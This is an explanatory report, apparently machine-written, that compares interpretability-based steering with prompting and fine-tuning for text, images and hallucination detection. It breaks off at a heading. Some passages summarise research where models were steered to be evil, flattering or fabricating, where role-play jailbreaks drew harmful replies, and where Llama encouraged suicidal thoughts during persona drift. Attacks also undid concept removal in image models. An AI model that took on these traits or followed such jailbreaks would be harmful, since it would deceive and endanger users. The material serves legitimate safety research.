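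Prompting scored highest, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders did badly. In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat the sparse autoencoder 94.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The larger model was much better at following prompts, while the scores for most other methods barely changed. The full fine-tuning result is less certain than the others because the researchers tested it on only 20 concepts and the smaller model.

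The methods ranked very differently at detecting a concept in a text. Difference of means had an AUC, the measure also used for the pneumonia models, of 0.942. Probes scored 0.940, asking a language model scored slightly lower at 0.929, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.695. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of this detection didn't require access to activations.

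Probes ranked second at detecting concepts but second to last at steering. A direction in the activations can indicate that a text is about baseball even if the model doesn't use that direction to write about baseball. Reading activations may therefore help a company recognise certain requests more than changing them would help a user get a different poem.

Wu and colleagues don't think the result settles what sparse autoencoders can do. They say the automatic system that labelled the features favours individual words over broader ideas. If a label is wrong, turning up the feature will produce the wrong concept, even if the feature itself works.

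### Two replies from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in May 2026 by labelling the features differently. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on and looked for the tag that this measurement predicted best. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

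With these labels, features from several forums scored around 0.6 on AxBench, about the same as LoRA had. Sparse autoencoders had originally scored below 0.2 on the same model. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose, possibly because "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than many of the automatic labels. LoRA might have improved on the simpler topics too, but its score came from the original benchmark. The method also selects topics that have a good feature, whereas a user wants to choose the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama-3.1-8B but couldn't steer it well.

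The paper doesn't recommend the technique for products. It describes the technique as "an exercise in controlled damage of the subject model" and as more useful for checking what a feature represents.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, also published in May, got better results by studying how prompts work. An instruction such as "be flattering" changes the model's activations, and they measured the change by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction. They found that it was large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and places where the answer could go either way, and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their version adds

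α × λ(x) × w, where λ(x) = max(0, x·u + c)

Here u and c are learned numbers used to calculate the steering strength at each token from its activations. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the whole system to reproduce the changes that successful prompts had made. Applied at every layer, it scored 0.871 on AxBench's 2B model at layer 20, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. Its answers contained the concept more reliably, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. Its lead over prompting fell from 0.140 on the 2B model to 0.045 on the 9B model, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

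Prompting was better than steering for many instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting produced the right format 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best version of steering. Using both worked better than using either alone, and one combination raised the figure to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. Developers can use both methods, so the combined results may matter more in practice than which method does better alone.

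Steering can work without anyone understanding the model. Heyman and Vandeputte's system learns its steering vectors from examples, as fine-tuning does, and a developer could use it without knowing what they represent. But Heyman and Vandeputte designed it after looking inside the model and finding that prompts act unevenly. This is a modest example of interpretability leading to better control. It helped the researchers, who could then offer users a method that requires no understanding of the model.

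### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) applied the difference of means to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Software writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the model answers questions under both. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Developers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that appeared during fine-tuning.

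Heyman and Vandeputte ran Anthropic's code on three small models and tried to make them evil, flattering or prone to fabrication. A language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so the fairest comparison uses the steering strength at which the answers are as coherent as those produced by prompting. The table gives the average score for the three traits, out of 100.

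| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors, as coherent as prompting | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Persona vectors, coherence of 80 out of 100 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Steering that imitates prompting, as coherent as prompting | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Persona vectors clearly changed the models' behaviour, but prompting changed it far more for the same loss of coherence. The newer steering method matched or beat prompting on all three models.

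These tests measured how well each method adds a bad trait, but developers are more likely to want to remove one. If an update made a chatbot flatter its users, its developer could subtract a flattery vector while preparing a proper fix. Telling the chatbot to stop flattering people would be even quicker. The table doesn't show which would work better, so the developer would have to try both.

### Asking for a particular amount

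Prompts might give weaker control when a user wants a certain degree of something, such as a retirement speech that is fairly formal but not stiff. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026; listed by ICLR as *A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models*) presents a way to measure this from outside the model.

A tester chooses a property that software can score, such as formality from 0 to 1, and divides the scale into N bands. The tester then sends the model many different requests from the same starting point, for example the same opening line of a conversation. The bands that the answers fall into are reachable from that starting point. The model is controllable over the bands that are reachable from nearly every starting point.

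The tester needs enough requests to be confident that an empty band is really out of reach. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/n rule, except that there are N bands to miss. If answers land in a band with probability p or more, the chance that m requests wrongly leave any such band empty is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and at least N requests. With ten bands, p = 5% and δ = 5%, that means 104 requests per starting point.

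Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to write stories with a given level of formality. After each attempt, software reported to the model how formal the story was and whether that was too much or too little. Without examples in the prompt, the models often overcorrected, and none could cover the full range within five attempts. With five examples, two of the three covered the range, and the better of those two, Qwen3-4B, typically missed the requested value by only 0.09.

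Larger models did better, but only slightly when they had no examples. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was still off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random formality. Plain requests are therefore a poor way to get an exact degree of formality from these models. The improvement to 0.09 came from a better prompt and feedback, without any change to the activations.

Steering strength is easy to adjust because it is set by a number, α, but doubling α need not double the formality. In the earlier layers AxBench tested, increasing the strength first made the concept more prominent and then less so, and with every method it made the answers less relevant to the request. AxBench also scored each method at its single best strength, so its scores don't show whether steering can hit an intermediate target.

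Cheng and colleagues' toolkit could test whether interpretability gives better control over generated text, since it works for any kind of control, including steering. It can show that a model never produces stories with a formality of 0.6, but it can't identify the cause inside the model. Its guarantees also apply only to the requests, starting points and scoring method that the tester chose. For someone who wants a slightly less formal speech, trying a few drafts is easier than using either the toolkit or interpretability.

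### Exact wording and format

Prompts are better than steering at getting a specific phrase into a text. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow versions of the same goals in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* A broad goal might be to express enthusiasm, a narrower one to express it as celebration, and the narrowest to use the word "hooray". They scored answers from 0 to 4, using a method much like AxBench's.

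On Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method scored 2.94 on the broad goals, about the same as prompting. On the narrowest goals, its score fell to 1.72, and the score for another steering method, difference of means, fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Prompting stayed at around 3 throughout. Steering might therefore make a birthday poem warmer about as well as a request would, but it would be a poor way to include the friend's name. Xu and colleagues tested only single replies and one goal at a time.

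For some formats, steering a model's activations can work better than prompting. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried to make Gemma-2-9B write entirely in lower-case letters. A direct instruction worked 80% of the time. Without any instruction, adding a difference of mean activations to the model's own activations worked about 96% of the time. Two sparse autoencoder features each worked more than 90% of the time, although their published labels had no obvious connection with lower case. Xie advises treating such labels as supplementary evidence. The practical benefit is small because a line of ordinary code can convert any text to lower case without error.

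### Larger models and long conversations

AxBench, both replies and Xu and colleagues' study used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, argue that long prompts can dilute instructions about style, most noticeably in smaller open models. The same instruction may work reliably in a leading model. If so, steering is most useful to people who run small models themselves, and users of the most popular chatbots need it less. Those users also can't use steering unless the company offers it, because the activations aren't public.

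The strongest results on larger models concern why chatbots sometimes stop behaving like helpful assistants. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's activations while it played up to 275 characters, such as a pirate or a ghost, and subtracted the average from its activations as an ordinary assistant. They used the resulting vector, v, to measure how assistant-like the model is at a given moment.

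They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional troubles or asked the models about their own nature. The user's latest message was a good predictor of how close the model was to its usual character, but a poor predictor of how much that had changed since the model's previous reply. This suggests that the kind of conversation affects drift more than its length does.

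To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues intervened only when the activations fell below a set position along v:

new x = x − v × min(x·v − τ, 0)

The product x·v is the model's position along v, where v has length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2v, which moves the model to 5. If the model is at 7, the formula changes nothing, unlike ordinary steering. But the value of τ that worked best was close to the model's average position as an ordinary assistant, so the method adjusts many normal replies too. It was useful only when applied at several layers at once.

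Tests on Qwen and Llama used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. The prompts had originally succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

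The evidence on long conversations consists of individual cases. In one, Llama gradually drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The intervention mitigated this, but the main comparison was with the same model without the intervention. A developer would also want to know whether a written reminder every few turns would work as well, since that takes fewer resources and works on models whose activations the developer can't access.

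The method could also make a chatbot worse at some harmless writing. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, also moved the models away from their usual character. A limit that keeps a chatbot steady with a distressed user might therefore make its pirate poems sound businesslike, and none of the four ability tests would have detected that.

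## Whether interpretability gives better control over generated images

Good control over a generated image means changing one thing by the right amount and leaving the rest alone. Suppose someone likes almost everything about a generated picture of a friend at a birthday party, but wants the same face a few years older, the same room in softer light, and the cake a little to the left. These changes are easy to describe, but the description doesn't specify exactly how much older or softer, or list everything that has to stay the same. A new picture generated from a longer prompt may get the age right but show a different person.

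### Turning up the prompt

Many diffusion models have a setting for how strongly the prompt affects the picture. It comes from a method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, they withheld the description of some pictures, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. At each denoising step, the network makes both predictions and the software combines them:

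combined prediction = (1 + w) × ε(z, c) − w × ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the description, ε(z, c) is the noise the network predicts with the description, and ε(z) is the noise it predicts without it. The guidance weight, w, exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. If the predictions for one value in the picture are 0.5 with the description and 0.2 without it, a weight of 3 gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. A weight of 0 gives 0.5, the ordinary prediction.

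A higher guidance weight w makes each picture a clearer example of its description, but it also makes the pictures more alike. In tests on small pictures, raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can recognise the pictures easily, from 54 to 260. The FID, which measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones as a set, improved slightly from 1.8 to 1.55 and then worsened to 26.2. Strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Guidance also slows generation, because the network has to run twice at every step.

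People can use guidance without knowing what any activation represents. But the guidance weight applies to the whole prompt, so increasing it can't make a person in the image five years older without changing the room.

### Sketches and poses

A drawing can specify a layout much better than a sentence can. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built ControlNet, which lets people guide Stable Diffusion with a sketch, an outline, a depth map or a stick figure in a certain pose. They froze the original network and trained a copy of part of it to take in the extra image. For one block of the network, the calculation is

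y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

where x is the set of activations entering the block, F is the frozen block, F′ is its trainable copy, and c is the sketch in numerical form. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the added term is zero and the model works exactly as it did before. Training then lets the sketch in gradually. The model doesn't improve gradually, though. It suddenly starts to follow the sketch, usually within 10,000 training steps.

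Each training step with ControlNet took about 34% more time and 23% more memory than training Stable Diffusion without it. When people ranked the results of several sketch-based methods from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), ControlNet averaged 4.28 for following the sketch and 4.22 for quality. An earlier method averaged 3.28 for following the sketch at one setting and 3.21 for quality at another.

A user could move the birthday cake by tracing the outlines in the picture, shifting the cake's outline to the left and generating the picture again. This specifies exactly where the cake should go, though outlines alone may not keep the friend's face recognisable. ControlNet adds this kind of control through further training. Its designers had to know how the network's blocks fit together, but not what the activations in them represent, so the method works without interpretability.

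### Editors that follow instructions

Most people can now edit a picture more easily by uploading it and saying what to change. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 systems on 1,000 edits that require some reasoning, such as showing a scene at a later time. An edit succeeded only if an AI judge gave it full marks for carrying out the instruction, preserving everything else and looking plausible. The best system, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, succeeded on 56.6% of the edits, and Nano Banana Pro on 54.6%. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst succeeded on 67.5% of changes over time, which include ageing, and 64% of spatial edits, but only 27% of logic puzzles.

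The party requests are easier than most of these because the user already knows what the result should look like. Yang and colleagues say that editors can often make plausible and consistent changes when the instruction states them explicitly, but that working out what the picture should show is harder. They added one language model to plan the edit and another to check the result. The combined system, which used an open image model, did better than most of the commercial systems without anyone having to examine the image model's activations.

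Moving an object seems to be harder than other simple edits, at least for open models. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) gives FLUX.2 Dev 4.24 for following instructions on general edits, but 3.23 on a group that includes moving and swapping objects. The model scored above 4 in both groups for preserving the rest of the picture, so it is more likely to have trouble moving the object than keeping everything else unchanged. The best commercial editor scored 3.99 overall, compared with 2.69 for the best open one. *MIEScore* (2026), which covers edits that combine several pictures, also finds that the commercial models GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro are among the most reliable at preserving the important parts of the originals.

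Small unwanted changes can add up when someone makes many edits in a row. *ACEdit* (2026) reports that after ten successive edits, an ordinary editor scored 3.03 out of 5 for preserving what it hadn't been asked to change. A new method raised the score to 3.85. A user who ages the friend's face one year at a time could therefore find that the room has changed too. Requesting all the years at once from the original picture avoids this problem, but the user then has to guess what the editor will produce for "ten years older".

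When an edit goes wrong, a user can find out which words caused it without access to the model's internals. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, repeatedly changed the wording of an instruction and measured how the edited picture changed. For "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the pictures showed snow only when the instruction included the word "snowing". This kind of testing, like masking words in text prompts, identifies the word that matters but doesn't offer a way to adjust the amount of snow.

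### Directions and sliders

Researchers who studied the insides of image generators found a way to ask for an amount. Before diffusion models took over, the leading generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. Around 2020, researchers showed that moving this list in a certain direction could change one property of the picture:

z′ = z + αn

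A user can make a generated face older by changing z to z + αn, where z is the list of numbers that produces the face, n is the direction for age, and α sets how far to move. A small α gives a slightly older face, and the user can adjust it until the face looks right. InterFaceGAN found such directions from labelled examples, for instance by looking for the boundary between young and old faces. GANSpace used no labels, but looked for the directions in which the network's internal values varied most, and people then worked out what each one did. However, changing one property may also change others that often occur with it, so making a face older may add glasses.

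Concept sliders brought this kind of control to diffusion models in 2023. According to *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), this work showed that a small trained addition to a model's weights can capture the variation in one attribute. A user can then apply more or less of the addition.

A slider for age is very close to what the user of the party picture wants. But it is more a product of fine-tuning than of interpretability, since a developer can train one without knowing how the model represents age. The GAN directions are a better example of control through interpretability, because researchers found them by examining how the network arranges faces internally.

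### Painting with features

Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model that needs only one to four steps. They generated pictures from 1.5 million captions and recorded what four parts of the network contributed at each of 256 positions in the picture. They then trained an autoencoder for each part. The best ones had a list of 5,120 features, of which at most 160 were active at any position. To change a picture while the model is making it, they add a feature f at the positions they choose:

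new Δᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼf

Δᵢⱼ is what that part of the network contributes at row i and column j, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the change there. In the researchers' app, a user paints the region to change, and A is zero outside that region. The user therefore controls where the image changes and by how much, which is difficult to do with a prompt.

If the model uses guidance, it amplifies the difference between its prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it. Adding the feature to both predictions therefore doesn't work well, so Surkov and colleagues add it to the prediction with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

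Researchers tested the features by generating pairs of pictures from the same noise and almost the same prompt, such as one of a cute little pig and one of a cute little bunny. Software marked the animal in each picture. The researchers then removed some of the features that distinguished one animal and added some that distinguished the other. They tried nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each. For a given amount of change to the original picture, editing features brought it closer to the new description than editing individual neurons or transferring the activations directly. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

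These results are less impressive as evidence that interpretability gives better control. Moving the activations across directly, which requires no interpretation, was also highly effective. The features also came from a picture the model had already made from the new prompt, so it could draw the change from a prompt alone. The features' added benefit was keeping more of the original picture. Instruction-based editors now offer that too, but the experiment didn't include one.

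The work showed that parts of the network specialise. One part mattered most for colours, materials, backgrounds and style, and another for objects and details. A developer who wanted softer light in an image of a cake, without changing the cake, would have some idea which part to adjust.

### Removing a concept

A user who doesn't want a horse in a picture can usually just not ask for one. A developer may have a harder task, such as making sure that a model never imitates a certain artist, whatever anyone asks. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used a sparse autoencoder for this. They gave each feature a score for each concept:

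score = (feature's share of all activity in pictures with the concept) − (its share in pictures without it)

They selected the highest-scoring features, about two per object on average. Whenever one of these is more active than usual, the software multiplies its weight by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept. This slows generation by about 10%.

They tested the method on a version of Stable Diffusion that had learned 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. The table compares it with SalUn, a method that fine-tunes the weights most relevant to the concept. "Similar content" means everything else in the target's category (objects or styles), and "other content" means everything in the other category.

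| Target | Method | Target removed | Similar content kept | Other content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Style | SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Object | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

Interpretability was clearly better than fine-tuning at removing styles, but worse at removing objects. After SAeUron removed an object, a classifier recognised the right style in only about three-quarters of the pictures.

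These scores also miss some of the damage, because a picture with a grey blob in place of the horse counts as a successful removal. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used a vision model to look for such faults. It found them in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2% of pictures made without any removal. For features from SDXL Turbo, the figures were 61% and 1%. The true rates may be higher, because in a smaller sample from a related method, 18 people found faults in 90.7% of the pictures, while the vision model found them in 39.5%.

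Cassano and colleagues traced the faults to activations that the model does not normally produce. At a medium strength, SAeUron pushed more than a quarter of the values outside their usual range. They had more success when they used the features only to find the object, then overwrote the activations at those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. This reduced the share of faulty pictures from 57% to 16.3% and raised the share with a recognisable style from 74.1% to 86.6%. It made no difference when removing human figures, where 31.4% of the pictures had faults with either method.

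The best version of this method averaged 95.3% over the three measures for objects, slightly ahead of SalUn's 94.3%, although it left faults in 22.5% of its pictures. Understanding where a model represents an object can therefore help remove that object, even when turning the feature down directly works poorly. The AxBench study found a similar gap in text, where probes detected concepts very well but steered the model very badly.

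Removal is also less secure than it first seemed. Cywiński and Deja reported that their method lost very little effectiveness when attackers searched for prompts that would bring the concept back. But when Cassano and colleagues attacked its removal of objects, the removal rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. In a test on nudity without such attacks, the method reduced the number of exposed body parts that software detected in 4,703 pictures from 743 to 18. A company that needs to block such pictures could use it alongside a filter on finished images, but the attack results are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

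### Building a picture in readable steps

Another approach makes the process readable without explaining the network. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break a request into simple steps. An image model makes a first picture, often a rough layout with grey placeholders, and then edits it one step at a time. For the birthday party, the steps might be to place the people, fill in the friend, add the cake and finish the room.

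They define two properties that such a process should have:

- **Readability** means that each step adds one distinct visual concept, so that a person can see what the step was for by looking at the picture.
- **Causal relevance** means that each step makes a lasting contribution to the final picture. If later steps erase its effect, there is no point in watching it.

To measure readability, Kim and colleagues had an AI judge look for a detail before and after the step that was supposed to add it. The score rose from 13 to 89 out of 100 for colours, from 9 to 75 for textures, and from 60 to 81 for shapes, which started higher because the placeholders already showed some of them. To measure causal relevance, they changed the colour in one instruction, for example by asking for a blue bowl instead of a red one. The judge's score for the new colour was 1 without the change, 85 just after the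 altered step and 90 in the final picture.

These tests show that the steps do what the plan states. The plan is also more trustworthy than Claude's account of how it added two numbers, because the image model actually receives each instruction. But what happens inside the image model during a step is still as hard to understand as before. Under the usual definition, only the plan is interpretable, and the method is a better-organised way of prompting.

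The effect on quality was mixed. Kim and colleagues compared the method with a single request to the same image model, Nano Banana:

| Test | Single request | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval: objects, colours and positions | 89.9 | 94.8 |
| GenEval, counting only | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| T2I-CompBench: combinations of attributes | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| ConceptMix: many concepts in one picture | 86.4 | 82.9 |
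| Four similar people with different features | 71.7 | 77.8 |

Working in steps helped most when a picture had to show several similar people, whom the model otherwise tended to merge. The share of these pictures with the right number of people rose from 72.4% to 87.7%. On ConceptMix, however, the method fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, even though breaking up the task ought to help there. Kim and colleagues blame unclear placeholders in crowded scenes. They point out that someone watching can catch such errors early. In their example, a layout had five trucks instead of four, and an extra instruction corrected it.

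The paper doesn't report how long the method takes, but a six-step plan requires generating six pictures instead of one. A fairer comparison would have let the single-request method generate six pictures and keep the best. The method also relies on each edit preserving earlier work, and the chains of ten edits show that ordinary editors don't always do this.

### Which kind of control is better

The methods differ in what they let a user specify and in what they tend to spoil.

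| Method | Precision | Side effects | Effort | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based editor | Good when words describe the change, vague about amounts | Unrequested changes that add up over many edits | A sentence | Anyone with access to the product |
| ControlNet | Exact about outlines and poses | Details missing from the sketch may change | A sketch, after a developer has trained the addition | People who can run and modify the model |
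| Concept slider | An adjustable amount of one attribute | Related attributes may change too | Training for each attribute | People who can run and modify the model |
| Autoencoder features | An adjustable amount at a chosen place | Frequent visible faults when removing objects | Training an autoencoder and working out what its features mean | People who can change the activations |
| Chain-of-Image Generation | One change per step | Miscounting, and trouble with crowded scenes | Several pictures for each result | Anyone with access to a language model and an editor |

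An editor or a sketch is the obvious choice for moving the cake. Features are better suited to softening the light or aging the face, where words don't convey well how much change the user wants. Even there, a slider would probably be enough, and so might asking an editor for three versions and picking one. Access is as much of an obstacle as it is with text, and the experiments with features used open models that are much weaker than today's leading editors. A company could still build a slider for age or light into its own product.

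The user studies described here don't settle which approach people prefer. ControlNet's participants compared ways of following a sketch. Cassano and colleagues asked 26 people to compare two ways of removing objects with the same kind of autoencoder. Participants chose the replacement method in 885 of the 927 cases where they had a preference, but they rated both pictures as bad in 231 of the other 256. A more useful study would give people a picture and a target, such as the same face looking five years older, and compare their results from an instruction-based editor with their results from a slider made from the model's features.

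## Whether interpretability helps catch a model's false statements

A user who asks an image editor for softer light can see whether it worked, but a reader can't tell from generated text alone whether a museum really opens at nine. When a model presents a false statement as fact without anyone intending it, researchers usually call the result a hallucination, although "fabrication" describes it better. Several methods flag likely fabrications so that people know what to look up. Some use only the model's output and others read its activations, so comparing them tests fairly directly whether examining the model's internals helps.

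### How often current models fabricate

The rate depends heavily on what one counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, which is different from how often its answers are false.

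Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most right answers, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. That makes its hallucination rate about 12/21, or 57%, although only about 13% of its full answers were false. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer many questions. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, though it is too small to know very much.

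Models' net scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The best score is now far higher, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Invented references, once a notorious fault of chatbots, have almost disappeared from the newest models, according to a Stanford study described in Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

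Developers' own figures warrant some caution. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% in the early afternoon to 2% by 5:20 p.m. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

### Looking it up

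The obvious way to check a statement is to compare it with a source. Software can do this in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. The software searches for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it as supported or not.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar process because they needed its labels to train a faster detector. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and check the names, dates, quantities and citations in long answers. To test this checker, they reworded Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. It caught 729, or 81%, but also flagged about 16% of the details they hadn't changed. A person who did their own searches agreed with the checker on 84% of 50 details from real answers.

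Checking each answer cost about $0.70 and took 45 seconds. The check is worthwhile for a museum page if generating the text saves the writer an hour. A service with 100 million outputs a day would spend $70 million a day at 2025 prices, so it couldn't check everything this way. Searching also fails when the web has no record of the fact or only an outdated one.

### Asking the same question ten times

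Software can also check a model's answer without sources, by repeating the question and seeing whether the answers agree. If the answer was a guess, it will often change. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked the same question repeatedly, sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a very similar wrong one.

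Their method samples ten answers and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The spread of the groups is the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. Suppose the software asks ten times when the museum opens. Five answers give nine o'clock, three give ten and two give half past nine. Then

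H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten answers give nine o'clock, they form one group with a share of 1, and H is 0. Ten different answers would give an H of ln 10, or about 2.3. The software flags a question when H is above a threshold.

Grouping answers by meaning stops "nine o'clock" and "9 a.m." from counting as a disagreement, but it can be too strict. When a model gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in others, the method treated the model as uncertain.

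More seriously, ten matching answers can all be wrong. If the museum changed its hours after the developer collected the training data, the model may give the old hours every time, and H will be 0. Farquhar says in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, a method that uses only a model's outputs, distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than a probe trained on the model's final activations. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.687 for the probe. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

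Asking a model whether it has made a mistake takes less compute than asking it the same question ten times. Obeso and colleagues tried the first method with two Llama models. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for short trivia answers, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 for sentences from long answers.

### Reading doubt from the activations

The probe that Obeso and colleagues built scores every token as the model writes it:

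p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the token's activations at a layer near the end of the network, w and b are numbers learned from the labelled answers, and σ turns the result into a probability. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" the error may be only in the last digits.

The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation to an answer and can flag a word as soon as it appears. Semantic entropy required ten new continuations for every name or date. Labelling is the expensive part of the probe. The researchers used about 25,000 answers from five open models, about 22,000 of them long. Labelling the long ones at $0.70 each would cost about $15,000, but a developer pays that only once.

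They also tried a stronger version that trains a small addition to the model's weights along with the probe. The addition can change what the model writes, though one setting kept the change very small with little loss of accuracy. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The training questions included some on medicine, but none came from the health and mathematics tests in the last two rows.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with fine-tuning |
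|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Long answers about health | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Even with an AUC of 0.9, the stronger probe can flag more true details than false ones. If its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the true details in long factual answers, it catches 72% of the false ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. Suppose the museum page has 100 names, dates and numbers, and five are false. The probe would flag about 13 details, of which three or four would be false. If each check takes a minute, the writer would spend 13 minutes checking instead of 100 and miss one or two errors. For many writers that would be worth it. A company could also have software look up only the flagged details.

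If only one detail in 100 is false, the probe still raises about ten false alarms and may miss the one error. As models improve, a detector has to be more precise for people to tolerate it.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make models stop and decline to answer when a token looked too doubtful. On a test of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% without the probe and got 28% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. As a share of all the questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. The researchers consider that trade-off impractical for real products.

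The probe misses false relations between real things. For example, a sentence in which neither name is false may still be wrong that a real senator opposed a real treaty. The scores also measure agreement with a web checker that itself made mistakes.

One result complicates the idea that the probe detects a model's own uncertainty. A probe attached to one model could usually detect fabrications in another model's text almost as well, with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probed model hadn't written the text, so its activations could reflect only how it processed the text as a reader. People without access to a commercial chatbot's internals can therefore check its answers by running them through an open model with a probe. However, the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model doesn't know enough to recognise a large one's mistakes.

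### Unfamiliar topics

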